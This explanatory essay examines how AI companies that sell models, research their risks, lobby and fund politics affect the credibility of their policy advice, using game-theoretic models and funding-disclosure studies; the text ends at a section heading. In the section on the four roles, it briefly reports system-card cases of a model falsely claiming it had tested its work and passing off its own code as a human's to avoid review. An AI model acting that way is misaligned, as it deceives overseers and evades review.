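# How corporate dual roles affect the credibility of industry participation in technology policy

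## What roles do AI companies combine, and what makes policy advice credible?

Companies that build artificial intelligence also help shape the laws that govern it. Their executives testify before legislatures, their lobbyists meet lawmakers in private, and several companies publish research on the dangers of the systems they sell. A company has a dual role when it acts in two or more of four capacities: seller of a technology, producer of research on its risks, advocate for policy, and funder of politics. Critics suspect that combining these roles compromises the companies' policy advice, while defenders answer that nobody else knows the technology as well.

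The dispute often confuses three questions: whether an audience trusts the company, whether the company gets the policy it wants, and whether what it says is true. Lawmakers may adopt text proposed by a company they distrust, and a company with a lot to gain may still be right.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), began selling a model named Claude Fable 5. It charged $10 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $50 per million of output. The launch announcement warned that, without safeguards, people could use the model to do serious damage in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical document dated the same day, covered Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for vetted partners. In a passage on chemical and biological risks, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards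 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Months earlier, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release of such a model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law a day later, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, and the government could block a release it found unacceptable. Amodei added that Anthropic intended to spend substantial money to support its proposals.

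That essay's author runs the company that built Fable 5 and knows things about the model that no congressional office could find out alone. The company had also begun charging for Fable 5 the day before. A legislator reading the essay had to decide whether the sale should count against the advice or whether the knowledge that comes with building the model outweighs it.

### The four roles

Anthropic is the clearest example because it fills all four roles in its own name. As a seller, it now offers a successor model at $8 and $40 per million tokens. Its sales page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists uses in coding, finance and science, and further down warns that people could misuse such a model for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build bioweapons.

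Anthropic's research on risk appears mainly in system cards, the test reports that accompany each major model. The June card is more than 300 pages long, and some of it is unflattering. Anthropic described one case in which the model claimed to have tested its work end to end when it had not, and another in which it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

As a policy advocate, Anthropic has published a detailed legislative programme. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, proposes rules that would require large developers to test their models, publish the results and submit to outside evaluation, with fines that rise with global revenue. OpenAI had issued its own governance proposal eight days earlier.

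Among the roles AI companies combine, political funding has the least settled boundary. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, bringing its total to $40 million. The company said the money pays only for public education and policy work and cannot go towards electing any candidate. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* nevertheless counts the gifts as half of the $80 million raised by what it calls an AI-aligned super PAC. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Both descriptions can be true, since a restricted gift may free other donors' money for campaigning.

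OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a rival group, which OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped to conceive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Both companies stress that they are independent of the political groups. OpenAI therefore counts as a political funder only if one attributes an executive's money to the firm. Strictly speaking, the donation was not OpenAI's, but voters who see the advertisements have little reason to make that distinction.

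In *Anthropic Against Itself*, written before either of Anthropic's gifts, the policy writer Anton Leicht lists a slightly different set of roles: frontier developer, neutral authority on AI's effects, policy advocate and political renegade. He thinks one company can no longer combine all four. Being a neutral authority requires more than doing research on risk, because people outside the company must also accept its results.

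### How companies take part in policy

Companies reach policymakers through several channels, some of them public and some not.

- Testimony puts an executive before legislators, on the record. Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 that people could misuse AI "on a grand scale", and recommended a testing and auditing regime, as a hostile opinion piece, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, recalls.
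- Written comments answer a government's call for views on a draft rule or plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all filed them in March 2025, when the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan.
- Private lobbying happens in meetings and calls. Reed Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI.
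- Model legislation is a bill that the company drafts itself. In October 2026 Anthropic's representatives were circulating one on Capitol Hill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.
- Standards work settles technical matters, such as how to test a model or secure it against theft. Company practice can end up inside legal compliance this way: the framework that Anthropic published to comply with California's transparency law, SB 53, grew largely out of a policy it had followed voluntarily since 2023.
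- Funded research covers grants to academics, payments to outside testers and free access to models. It can produce knowledge that nobody else would pay for, and it leaves the recipients with a reason to stay on good terms with the company.
- Election spending works on who holds office. Think Big, a committee that draws most of its money from the super PAC Brockman supports, spent over $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had backed AI regulation and who lost his race for Congress, Scripps News found.

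Industry influence is less formal than this list suggests. For *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry exerts influence. Agenda-setting, or deciding what the debate is about, came up in 15 interviews and advocacy in 13. Ten experts mentioned academic capture, in which researchers come to depend on industry, and nine mentioned information management. Seven mentioned the social standing of AI companies, and seven mentioned their influence over the media. These counts reflect the views of a small group of specialists and don't measure how much any channel changes a law.

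The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state AI bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. This pattern is consistent with industry influence, but also with the simpler explanation that legislators pass what companies have already shown to be workable. The comparison does not distinguish between the two.

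### Expertise and trustworthiness

Credibility is the degree to which an audience believes a speaker because it thinks the speaker knows the truth and is telling it. Psychologists call these two parts expertise and trustworthiness. The idea goes back to postwar research at Yale University. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles and changed only the supposed source. Some students were told that an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Both groups learned the facts about equally well, but more students moved towards the article's conclusion when they respected the source. Four weeks later this difference had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

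Oppenheimer knew more physics than Pravda, and American students had more reason to think him honest. Because he had the advantage in both expertise and trustworthiness, the experiment doesn't show how people judge a source that is stronger in one but weaker in the other. Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley explicitly described these two parts of credibility two years later. An AI company giving advice on AI law is close to a textbook case of conflict between them.

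An AI company's expertise comes from building and running its product. Anthropic could test Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, and it can watch how customers use its models. Leicht points out that the developer may be best able to trace the harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack to the model, and that this advantage grows if the strongest systems stay inside the laboratories. Outsiders can also test models. Before the Fable 5 launch, testers in an external bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards generally. Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief testing window. But outsiders need the developer to give them access if they are to test a model before its release.

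The same work also gives the company a financial stake. Anthropic earns money from each token, and it has had public shareholders since November 2026. *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that before the listing the company repeatedly warned investors it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Eleven days after Amodei appeared at the Nasdaq for the listing, he published a new outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* described it as more detailed than anything from the other large developers.

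An AI company's commercial stake can bias its policy advice in more than one direction, which makes the advice harder to judge. The company has an obvious reason to play down hazards, but it also has reasons to play them up, because a dangerous capability is often a valuable one. The Fable 5 launch page advertises Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, and the system card treats the same capabilities as a hazard.

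A company may also profit from regulation. The American Conservative argues that the slowdown Amodei called for in September would burden young competitors and protect incumbents. Anthropic's June proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), partly addresses that charge. It would cover only developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most start-ups would be exempt, but a well-financed challenger would not. A legislator who wants to correct for the company's bias must first work out its direction, which formal models of advice usually assume the listener already knows.

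### Conflict of interest, capture and legible motives

A conflict of interest is a situation in which an adviser's private interest could bias its advice, whether or not it does. Showing that a company has a conflict therefore doesn't show whether it is honest. Anthropic uses the idea this way in its own framework, where it proposes requiring independent evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer they assess and suggests that they disclose their funding, shareholdings and board seats. Any frontier developer advising on frontier AI law would fail that test because it has a financial interest in the outcome.

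One passage of the June system card shows why a company's dual role matters even when everyone acts in good faith. Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5 could help people create novel, rather than known, chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model did not cross that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The people who made this close call worked for the company that would profit from the release. They may have been right, but readers outside the company have to take much of that on trust, and the company's candour about its doubt helps only somewhat.

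Regulatory capture is an outcome in which regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation or rules that stress some goals over others. In October 2025, by contrast, David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, which would mean too much regulation. The reporter Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Even if he is right about their sincerity, that does not refute the accusation, because sincere people can ask for rules that happen to favour their employer. It is also possible for a company with cynical motives to ask for rules that protect the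 public.

Legibility of motives is how easily an audience can tell what a speaker wants and why. Leicht argues that it matters more as AI policy becomes partisan, because being right on the merits is no longer enough. Even an honest company's motives can be hard to read. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump dismissed the request because it was so unusual, but another listener might see that as a sign of sincerity, since granting the request would cost the companies money.

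More information about a company's actions does not always settle questions about its motives. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, including $500 billion in computing deals and a revised safety policy that dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including its support for SB 53 and the delayed release of Mythos, but conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive behind each.

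### Why governments ask anyway

Governments rarely avoid this difficulty by refusing to consult the companies. The most obvious reason is that they know too little about the technology. Amodei cites the old argument that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei is an interested party, but both arguments long predate AI and also apply to aircraft and medicines. A rule that nobody has checked against engineering practice may require tests that do not exist or miss the most important risks.

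Companies also deserve a hearing because they must obey the law and can say what compliance would cost. Their support also helps legislators, who can answer the claim that a bill would destroy the industry by naming one large developer in favour of it. Leicht describes Anthropic's backing as serving this purpose. Such an endorsement is useful only because the company sells AI. This commercial interest makes the company more credible when it says a rule is bearable, even though it makes the company less credible on the dangers of AI.

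This dependence on industry results partly from governments' own choices about what expertise to build. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and civil society, and non-industry funding for AI research. Until that exists, company proposals will tend to be most complete where the companies' own needs are clearest. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal spelled out preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, far more fully than the methods for measuring risk or the institutions that would assess it. The institute concluded that much of that unfinished work falls to policymakers.

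## Why would a careful listener discount an interested company's advice?

Discounting a statement means giving it less weight because the speaker gains if others believe it. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model poses a serious danger, and the company that built it issues a warning. A candid company warns 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time, by mistake, when it is not. A company that expects to profit from alarm always warns, whether or not the danger is real.

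Suppose 200 of 1,000 such models are dangerous. Candid companies would warn about 180 of the dangerous models and 80 of the harmless ones, so 180 of their 260 warnings would be right. A warning from a company known to be candid therefore raises the chance of danger from 20% to 69%. Self-interested companies would warn about all 1,000 models, so their warnings leave the chance at 20%. If the legislator thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind, the expected number of warnings is 630, of which 190 would be right, and a warning raises the chance only to 30%.

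A self-interested company may employ excellent scientists, but their expertise doesn't help a legislator, because the company would have issued the same warning whatever they found.

If a company always warns of danger, however, its warning gives the legislator no reason to raise or lower their estimate of the danger. Belief should fall below 20% only if the company warns more often when there is no danger than when there is. Political messages can have a similar reverse effect. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes scenarios in which a rational voter would like a candidate more after hearing something bad about them, a reaction that other researchers sometimes attribute to wishful thinking.

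The warning also changes what the legislator thinks of the company. Only 130 of the 630 warnings come from candid companies, so the legislator's estimate of the chance that this company is candid drops from 50% to 21% after the warning. Even if the danger later proves real, the estimate recovers only to 47%. A candid company therefore loses some of its reputation by telling the truth, because a self-interested company would have given the same warning.

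AI companies complicate this because they may have reasons either to exaggerate dangers or to play them down. Suppose half of all companies are candid, a quarter always warn and a quarter always reassure. A warning then raises the legislator's estimate of the chance of danger to 37%, and a reassurance lowers it to 10%, compared with 3% if the company were certainly candid. The legislator therefore has to discount both statements. All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. In practice, people disagree mostly about how many companies are candid.

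### How bias limits what a company can say

The self-interested company in this example issues warnings by a fixed rule. A more strategic company would choose its words for their effect, and a careful listener would allow for that. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when both sides think ahead. They studied cheap talk, which is a statement that the speaker can make without penalty or expense and that the listener cannot check.

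*Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course (Wolitzky, 2024) covers the simplest case, which is applied to regulation here. The danger from a technology is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows *t*. The regulator chooses how strict a rule to impose, *a*, and wants it to equal *t*. The company wants the rule to be stricter than that by a fixed amount *b*, its bias, which the regulator knows. Each side loses the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants, so the regulator's payoff is −(*a* − *t*)² and the company's is −(*a* − *t* − *b*)².

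Exact, honest reporting cannot last in this setting. If the danger is 0.5 and the company's bias is 0.1, the company wants a rule of 0.6. It would report 0.6 to a regulator who believed every figure. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the company would report 0.7, and the exaggeration would keep growing.

A vague statement can survive. Let the company say only that the danger is "low" or "high", with the line between them at some cutoff *c*. On hearing "low", the regulator picks the middle of the low range, *c*/2. On hearing "high", it picks the middle of the high range, (1 + *c*)/2. The company will use the words honestly only if, when the danger lies exactly at the cutoff, it likes the two rules equally. At that point it wants a rule of *c* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the two:

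*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The company can convey whether the danger is below or above 0.3, and the regulator responds with a rule of 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is 0.2, the company wants a rule of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to exaggerate. A smaller bias lets the company convey more detail. At 0.05, it can distinguish three levels, with cutoffs at about 0.13 and 0.47. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the low range disappears and the company can convey nothing.

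The ranges are unequal because the company wants strict rules. It can be fairly precise when it says a danger is small, since that claim goes against its bias, but it can only be vague when it says a danger is large. The pattern is reversed for a company that wants lax rules.

Even so, a moderately biased adviser is well worth hearing. Without advice, the regulator's average squared error in this example is 0.083. The two-word message from a company with a bias of 0.1 reduces it to 0.031. The company benefits too, because its expected loss is this error plus the square of its bias. It would be better off if it could commit to telling the whole truth.

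Distrust can also sustain itself. Sobel (2007) notes in the survey *Signaling Games* that any cheap-talk game has a possible "babbling" outcome, in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says. The speaker then has no reason to choose words carefully, so the listener is right to ignore them. This can happen even when both sides want exactly the same thing.

Cheap talk about a single quantity also fails if the company wants the same rule whatever the facts, though the company may still be able to make honest comparisons. Sobel describes work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a speaker who can't credibly report the sizes of two quantities can credibly say which is larger. By this reasoning, a company that always wants more attention for AI risk could say truthfully whether cyberattacks or biological weapons worry it more, but only if it gains nothing from ranking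 one above the other. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because even a slight preference over the outcomes might determine what the speaker says.

Legislators often have to guess at an adviser's bias, which is the biggest gap between the model and AI policy. Disclosing that bias would help, though perhaps not enough. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, listeners only partly discounted an expert's recommendation. The results suggested that disclosing an expert's incentives can improve communication but does not guarantee unbiased advice.

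### Evidence, costly signals and admissions

A company can make its advice more credible than cheap talk in three ways. The most direct is to offer evidence that others can check. Sobel traces the theory to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who studied speakers who can stay silent but cannot lie. Suppose auditors score every company's safeguards from 0 to 100, and each company decides whether to publish its score. If nobody publishes, listeners assume an average score of 50, so every company above 50 has a reason to publish. Listeners then assume that the silent companies average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until every company except the worst has a reason to publish. Listeners therefore have reason to suspect a company that stays silent, since it would have published a good score.

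Sobel notes that the result requires the speaker and listener to agree on what counts as better news. Listeners must also know that the company has the evidence, and the company must have no innocent reason to withhold it. AI companies sometimes have such a reason, since the full results of a test on biological weapons could help someone build them.

A company's credibility also depends on what it can prove. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides by Sobel (2007), gives the example of a pianist who can show that she plays at least this well but not that she plays no better, since she might be playing badly on purpose. Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same asymmetry. A company can show that its model can break into a computer network, but a failed attempt does not prove that the model can't. The slides imply that this asymmetry helps only companies that want strict rules. Such a company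 can prove its case, and listeners will doubt it if it offers no proof. A company that wants lax rules gains little from being able to prove danger, because it would rather not do so.

Many corporate statements fall between checkable evidence and cheap talk, because lying is possible but expensive. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies communication of this kind. A company that misleads its investors, for instance, risks lawsuits and penalties, so its statements to them deserve more weight than an executive's forecast in an interview, even if outsiders can't check either.

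A company can also send a costly signal, an action that reveals a motive because a speaker without that motive would not find it worth taking. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, an able worker takes a difficult degree to impress employers, and the degree is informative because a less able worker would find it harder to get.

Postponing a product is evidence of a company's sincerity only if it costs a sincere company less than an insincere one. Suppose being believed is worth $10 million to any company. Postponing costs an insincere company $12 million but a sincere one only $6 million, because the sincere company expects the delay to help it avoid an accident. Only the sincere company will postpone, so the regulator can tell which one it is. If the delay costs both companies $6 million, both will postpone and the regulator learns nothing. The same comparison applies to the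 delays that AI companies announced in 2026, since a company whose product was not ready would have given up very little.

David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that an adviser who can publicly burn money (spend it to no purpose) may be able to convey more than one who can only talk. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) builds on their work. Political donations are a poor substitute for burned money because they may buy the result the donor wants. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action shows that the company cares about AI policy, but a company might have given that money either because it was worried about AI or because it expected to benefit.

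A company can also make a statement against interest, one that would harm it if acted on. In the opening example, a company that profits from alarm might say that a model is safe. Only a candid company would say this, so the legislator can put the chance of danger at 3%, despite having thought the company as likely to be self-interested as candid. Psychologists have tested whether real audiences reason this way.

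The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. Suppose a legislator puts the chance of danger at 20% and would vote for strict rules only if that estimate rose above 75%. A warning from a candid company raises the estimate to 69%, which doesn't change the vote, so the company's advice has no practical value to this legislator. Another company dislikes regulation and rarely concedes anything. It admits to danger in 30% of the cases where danger exists and in 1% of the cases where it does not. Its usual denials lower the legislator's estimate only to 15%, but an admission raises it to 88%, and the legislator votes for the rules.

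The adviser in this example leans the same way as the legislator. Calvert concluded that a rational decision maker may seek out such advisers, even though this looks closed-minded. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts leaders to a harmful proposal in a way that neutral advice cannot. Both arguments depend on knowing which way the adviser leans. If an apparent admission actually serves the adviser's interests, a legislator who relies on it makes a serious mistake.

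### Is support for regulation against a company's interest?

An AI company that asks for regulation seems to be making an admission against its own interest, because it appears to invite costs and delays it could have avoided. This impression assumes that regulation hurts the companies it covers, which economists have doubted for more than fifty years.

George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its products and fix its prices. The benefits go to a few firms, which have strong reason to lobby for them, while the costs are spread over so many customers that each barely notices. Citing Stigler, Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that laws written for a particular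 technology tend to entrench the companies already selling it, and expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

A company can profit from a law that raises its own costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in 1983 as raising rivals' costs. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $50 million a year. That is 0.5% of revenue for a market leader with $10 billion in revenue, but 25% for a challenger with $200 million. If the challenger gives up and the leader makes an extra $80 million from the challenger's former customers, the leader is $30 million better off. The leader can therefore truthfully tell legislators that the law will be expensive for it, yet support the law out of self-interest.

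Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in the same year why people support such laws. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, backed them because they closed the bootleggers' legal competitors. The Baptists supplied a respectable public argument, which let politicians do what the bootleggers also wanted.

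In Yandle's story the two groups are separate, so a legislator can listen to the Baptists and ignore the bootleggers. An AI company with a dual role may be both at once, because it publishes research on the danger, makes the moral argument for a law and sells the product that the law might protect. Listeners who want to hear that argument from someone who doesn't sell the product have to look outside the company. Yandle's story does not imply that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol or insincere.

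Some features of the AI industry make it plausible that large developers would lobby for rules that keep out new firms. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly. Training a model is extremely expensive, while serving another customer costs little, so large developers have lower average costs. They warned regulators to watch for such strategic lobbying. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, discloses support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, so the warning is something of a statement against interest. The think tank R Street likewise argues that efforts to regulate the risks of AI could let industry steer the rules to its own advantage.

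The same economics also weakens the suspicion. If the cost of training already keeps most challengers away from the frontier, a safety law adds little protection for the leaders, and its costs may fall mainly on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would also exempt most start-ups. Under such rules, a leader can raise other leaders' costs but not a small firm's. If the government can block a release, as Amodei proposed, the leader may lose months of sales while a rival below the threshold keeps selling.

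Companies may back regulation to raise their rivals' costs, so support from those rivals is also informative. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, observed that challengers as well as market leaders were asking governments to intervene. A challenger is unlikely to seek rules that raise its own costs just to hurt its rivals, although it may have other reasons to want rules, such as reassuring customers.

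A company may also benefit from a law that benefits everyone else. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* models one firm that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a specialised use. In the model, weak rules aimed mainly at the second firm can lead to less investment in safety than no rules, though well-chosen rules for both can leave both firms better off. A general-purpose developer that asks for rules on the firms using its models therefore deserves more suspicion than one that asks for rules on itself.

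A company's specific requests therefore reveal more about its motives than its general support for regulation does. An exemption for small firms goes against a strategy of raising rivals' costs. Federal preemption of state laws, which OpenAI's June 2026 proposal spelled out in detail, relieves every developer of a burden. A legislator can reasonably give more credit for clauses that cost the company something than for those that save it money.

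### Speaking to regulators and customers at once

The discussion so far has assumed one listener, but regulators, customers and investors all hear a company's public statements, and the company may want them to believe different things. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked whether a second audience makes a speaker more honest.

In this model, the speaker knows which of two things is true and makes a claim that nobody can check. Each audience then acts on what it believes. Suppose an AI company knows whether its new system is powerful or weak. Either way, it wants customers to think the system is powerful and regulators, who regard power as dangerous, to think it is weak. The table shows invented figures for what the company gains by telling each audience the truth instead of lying.

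| True state | Customers | Regulators | Both together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model is powerful | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| The model is weak | −1 | +3 | +2 |

In private meetings, neither customers nor regulators can trust the company, because it would gain by exaggerating a weak model to customers and hiding a powerful one from regulators. In public, it must tell both audiences the same thing, and it does better by being honest whether its model is weak or powerful. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. They compare the company to a firm that wants its lenders to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

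A second audience can also make a company less honest. Suppose the company would be honest with regulators in private, because it gains 1 by telling them about a powerful model and 3 by telling them about a weak one. If boasting to customers about a weak model is worth 4, the company will lie in public. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, the customers have subverted an honest relationship with the regulators. Private lobbying may therefore be more truthful than public testimony, even though it looks worse. Farrell and Gibbons give the similar example of a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less frank if the candidate will read it.

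An AI company's claim is more credible when one audience's reaction helps the company and another's hurts it. When Anthropic advertises Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities, it may attract customers and alarm regulators. If the company wants to avoid strict rules, alarming regulators hurts it, so it has less reason to exaggerate. If it would benefit from strict rules, it gains from both reactions, and having two audiences does not discourage exaggeration. The theory therefore can't settle the argument about such announcements until someone establishes what the company wants from the regulator.

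Sometimes a speaker prefers to stay vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with one promotion to offer and two candidates who will each leave if they learn they have lost. The boss keeps both by saying nothing. A company might similarly leave its position on a bill unclear so that investors expect light rules while safety advocates expect strict ones. Farrell and Gibbons's model leaves out reputation, which can lead a company to be honest even when honesty hurts its short-term interest. Battaglini and Makarov provide some experimental support for the basic idea in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, where adding another audience changed the communication between a speaker and a listener in the laboratory.

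### When motive is evidence and when it is a fallacy

Under these models, it is reasonable to argue that a company's word adds little because it profits from alarm, but it is a fallacy to conclude that the danger is therefore imaginary. In the opening example, the legislator who knows the company is self-interested still puts the chance of danger at 20%, because the reasons for that estimate don't depend on what the company said.

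A careful listener asks whether the company would have made the same claim if it were false. A financial stake matters only to the extent that it affects whether the company would have done so. A company may gain a great deal from a true claim that it would not have made had it been false, perhaps because outsiders could easily have exposed it. A company with almost nothing at stake may also repeat a claim out of habit, without checking the facts.

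A company's motive matters most when it asks others to take its word, as with Anthropic's close call on Mythos 5 and novel weapons. Motive matters much less when the company offers an argument. Anyone can read Anthropic's proposed thresholds and work out which developers they would cover, whatever Anthropic's reasons for choosing them. Motive is still relevant to what the company may have left out, because a selection of true facts can mislead, and a careful listener can respond by looking for the missing facts.

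Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* that AI safety offers powerful organisations enormous potential for regulatory capture. The paper describes the harms that captured safety rules could cause and criticises several proposals for preventing them. It focuses on what rules would do and whom they would enrich. Evidence of a commercial motive is therefore a good reason to examine a bill for hidden advantages, but it cannot show that the bill contains any, much less that the risk the bill addresses does not exist.

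People who allege regulatory capture may have interests of their own. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reverse regulatory capture*, describes how an industry can warn of capture to defeat regulation it dislikes. The accusation works best on people who already distrust large companies, so their distrust ends up helping the companies that want no rules. An investor in start-ups who says a safety bill favors the market leaders has money at stake, as do the leaders when they call the bill essential. A legislator who discounts both can still read the bill to find out who would have to pay.

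## Do people trust research less when a company paid for it?

People usually trust research less when an experimenter points out that a company paid for it and then asks for their opinion. The effect often disappears when they come across the same fact during a task similar to their ordinary work. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where drug companies fund many trials of their own products and journals require authors to disclose the funding.

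### Experiments that found a discount

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) gave 269 American internists (specialists in adult medicine) abstracts of three trials of fictitious drugs. The researchers varied each trial's rigour (high, medium or low) by changing features such as its size, blinding and length of follow-up. They also varied the funding statement, which listed a large drug company, the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder.

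The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in the better ones. But regardless of a trial's quality, they considered it less rigorous if industry had funded it, had less confidence in its results, and were about half as willing to prescribe the drug as when NIH had funded the trial.

This discount could be reasonable even for doctors who understand methods. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that a reader can't easily tell whether a company withheld data, left unfavourable trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. But the study's design also made a discount likely. According to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, which published the study, the doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding. In the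 industry version, the lead author also had financial ties to the company, according to an NEJM summary, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of funding.

Lacasse and Leo (2011) found the largest effect in one of the smallest studies, *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*. They asked 50 clinicians at an American hospital to read about a trial of Serovux, an invented antidepressant for children. In the first version, the professor presenting the trial had public funding, took no money from industry and wrote the paper with colleagues. In the second, the professor earned about $100,000 a year as a consultant to the manufacturer, and an unlisted medical writer had written the paper. The clinicians rated the credibility of the first version at 24 points out of 35 and the second at 15. That gap is 1.4 times the typical spread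 of ratings within each group (d = 1.4), which is very large for such an experiment. None of the ten physicians who read the second version recommended the drug.

These clinicians were reacting to more than money. Ghostwriting, unlike an openly disclosed grant, is deceptive, and Lacasse and Leo acknowledge that they can't separate the two. They also described the conflict before the findings, while journals normally put it at the end. Both belong to a group that campaigns against misleading drug promotion, which they disclosed.

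Conflicts of interest also reduce trust in economic research. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of Americans for *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. Respondents rated how much they believed a finding, then learned of a conflict of interest and reported how it affected their trust, which fell by 28% on average. Chicago Booth, the business school where some of the researchers work, reports a drop of about a third for the general public, 29% for rank-and-file economists and 25% for leaders in the field.

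The size of a payment made little difference. Trust fell by 37% if the author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44% if the fee was $1 million. Control over data mattered more. When a company supplied private data and kept the right to review the results, trust fell by 52%. When it gave up that right, trust rose by 12%. This matters for AI because developers control access to the unreleased models that outside researchers want to test.

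Barrios and colleagues argue that 28% understates how much a conflict reduces a paper's value to readers, because readers suspect conflicts before anyone discloses them. In a simplified example, a paper without a conflict is worth 100 to a reader and a paper with one is worth 61. The reader expects 39% of papers to have conflicts, the share of potentially conflicted papers that the researchers counted in the *American Economic Review*, so a paper of unknown status is worth about 85. Learning of a conflict lowers its value from 85 to 61, a fall of 28%, but the paper is worth 39% less than one known to have no conflict. Readers also treat independent researchers' work as slightly suspect when they can't tell that it is independent.

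The respondents knew that the survey was about conflicts of interest, and they were asked directly what difference each conflict made. Some may have worried that answering "none" would look naive.

### Can a trusted partner repair the damage?

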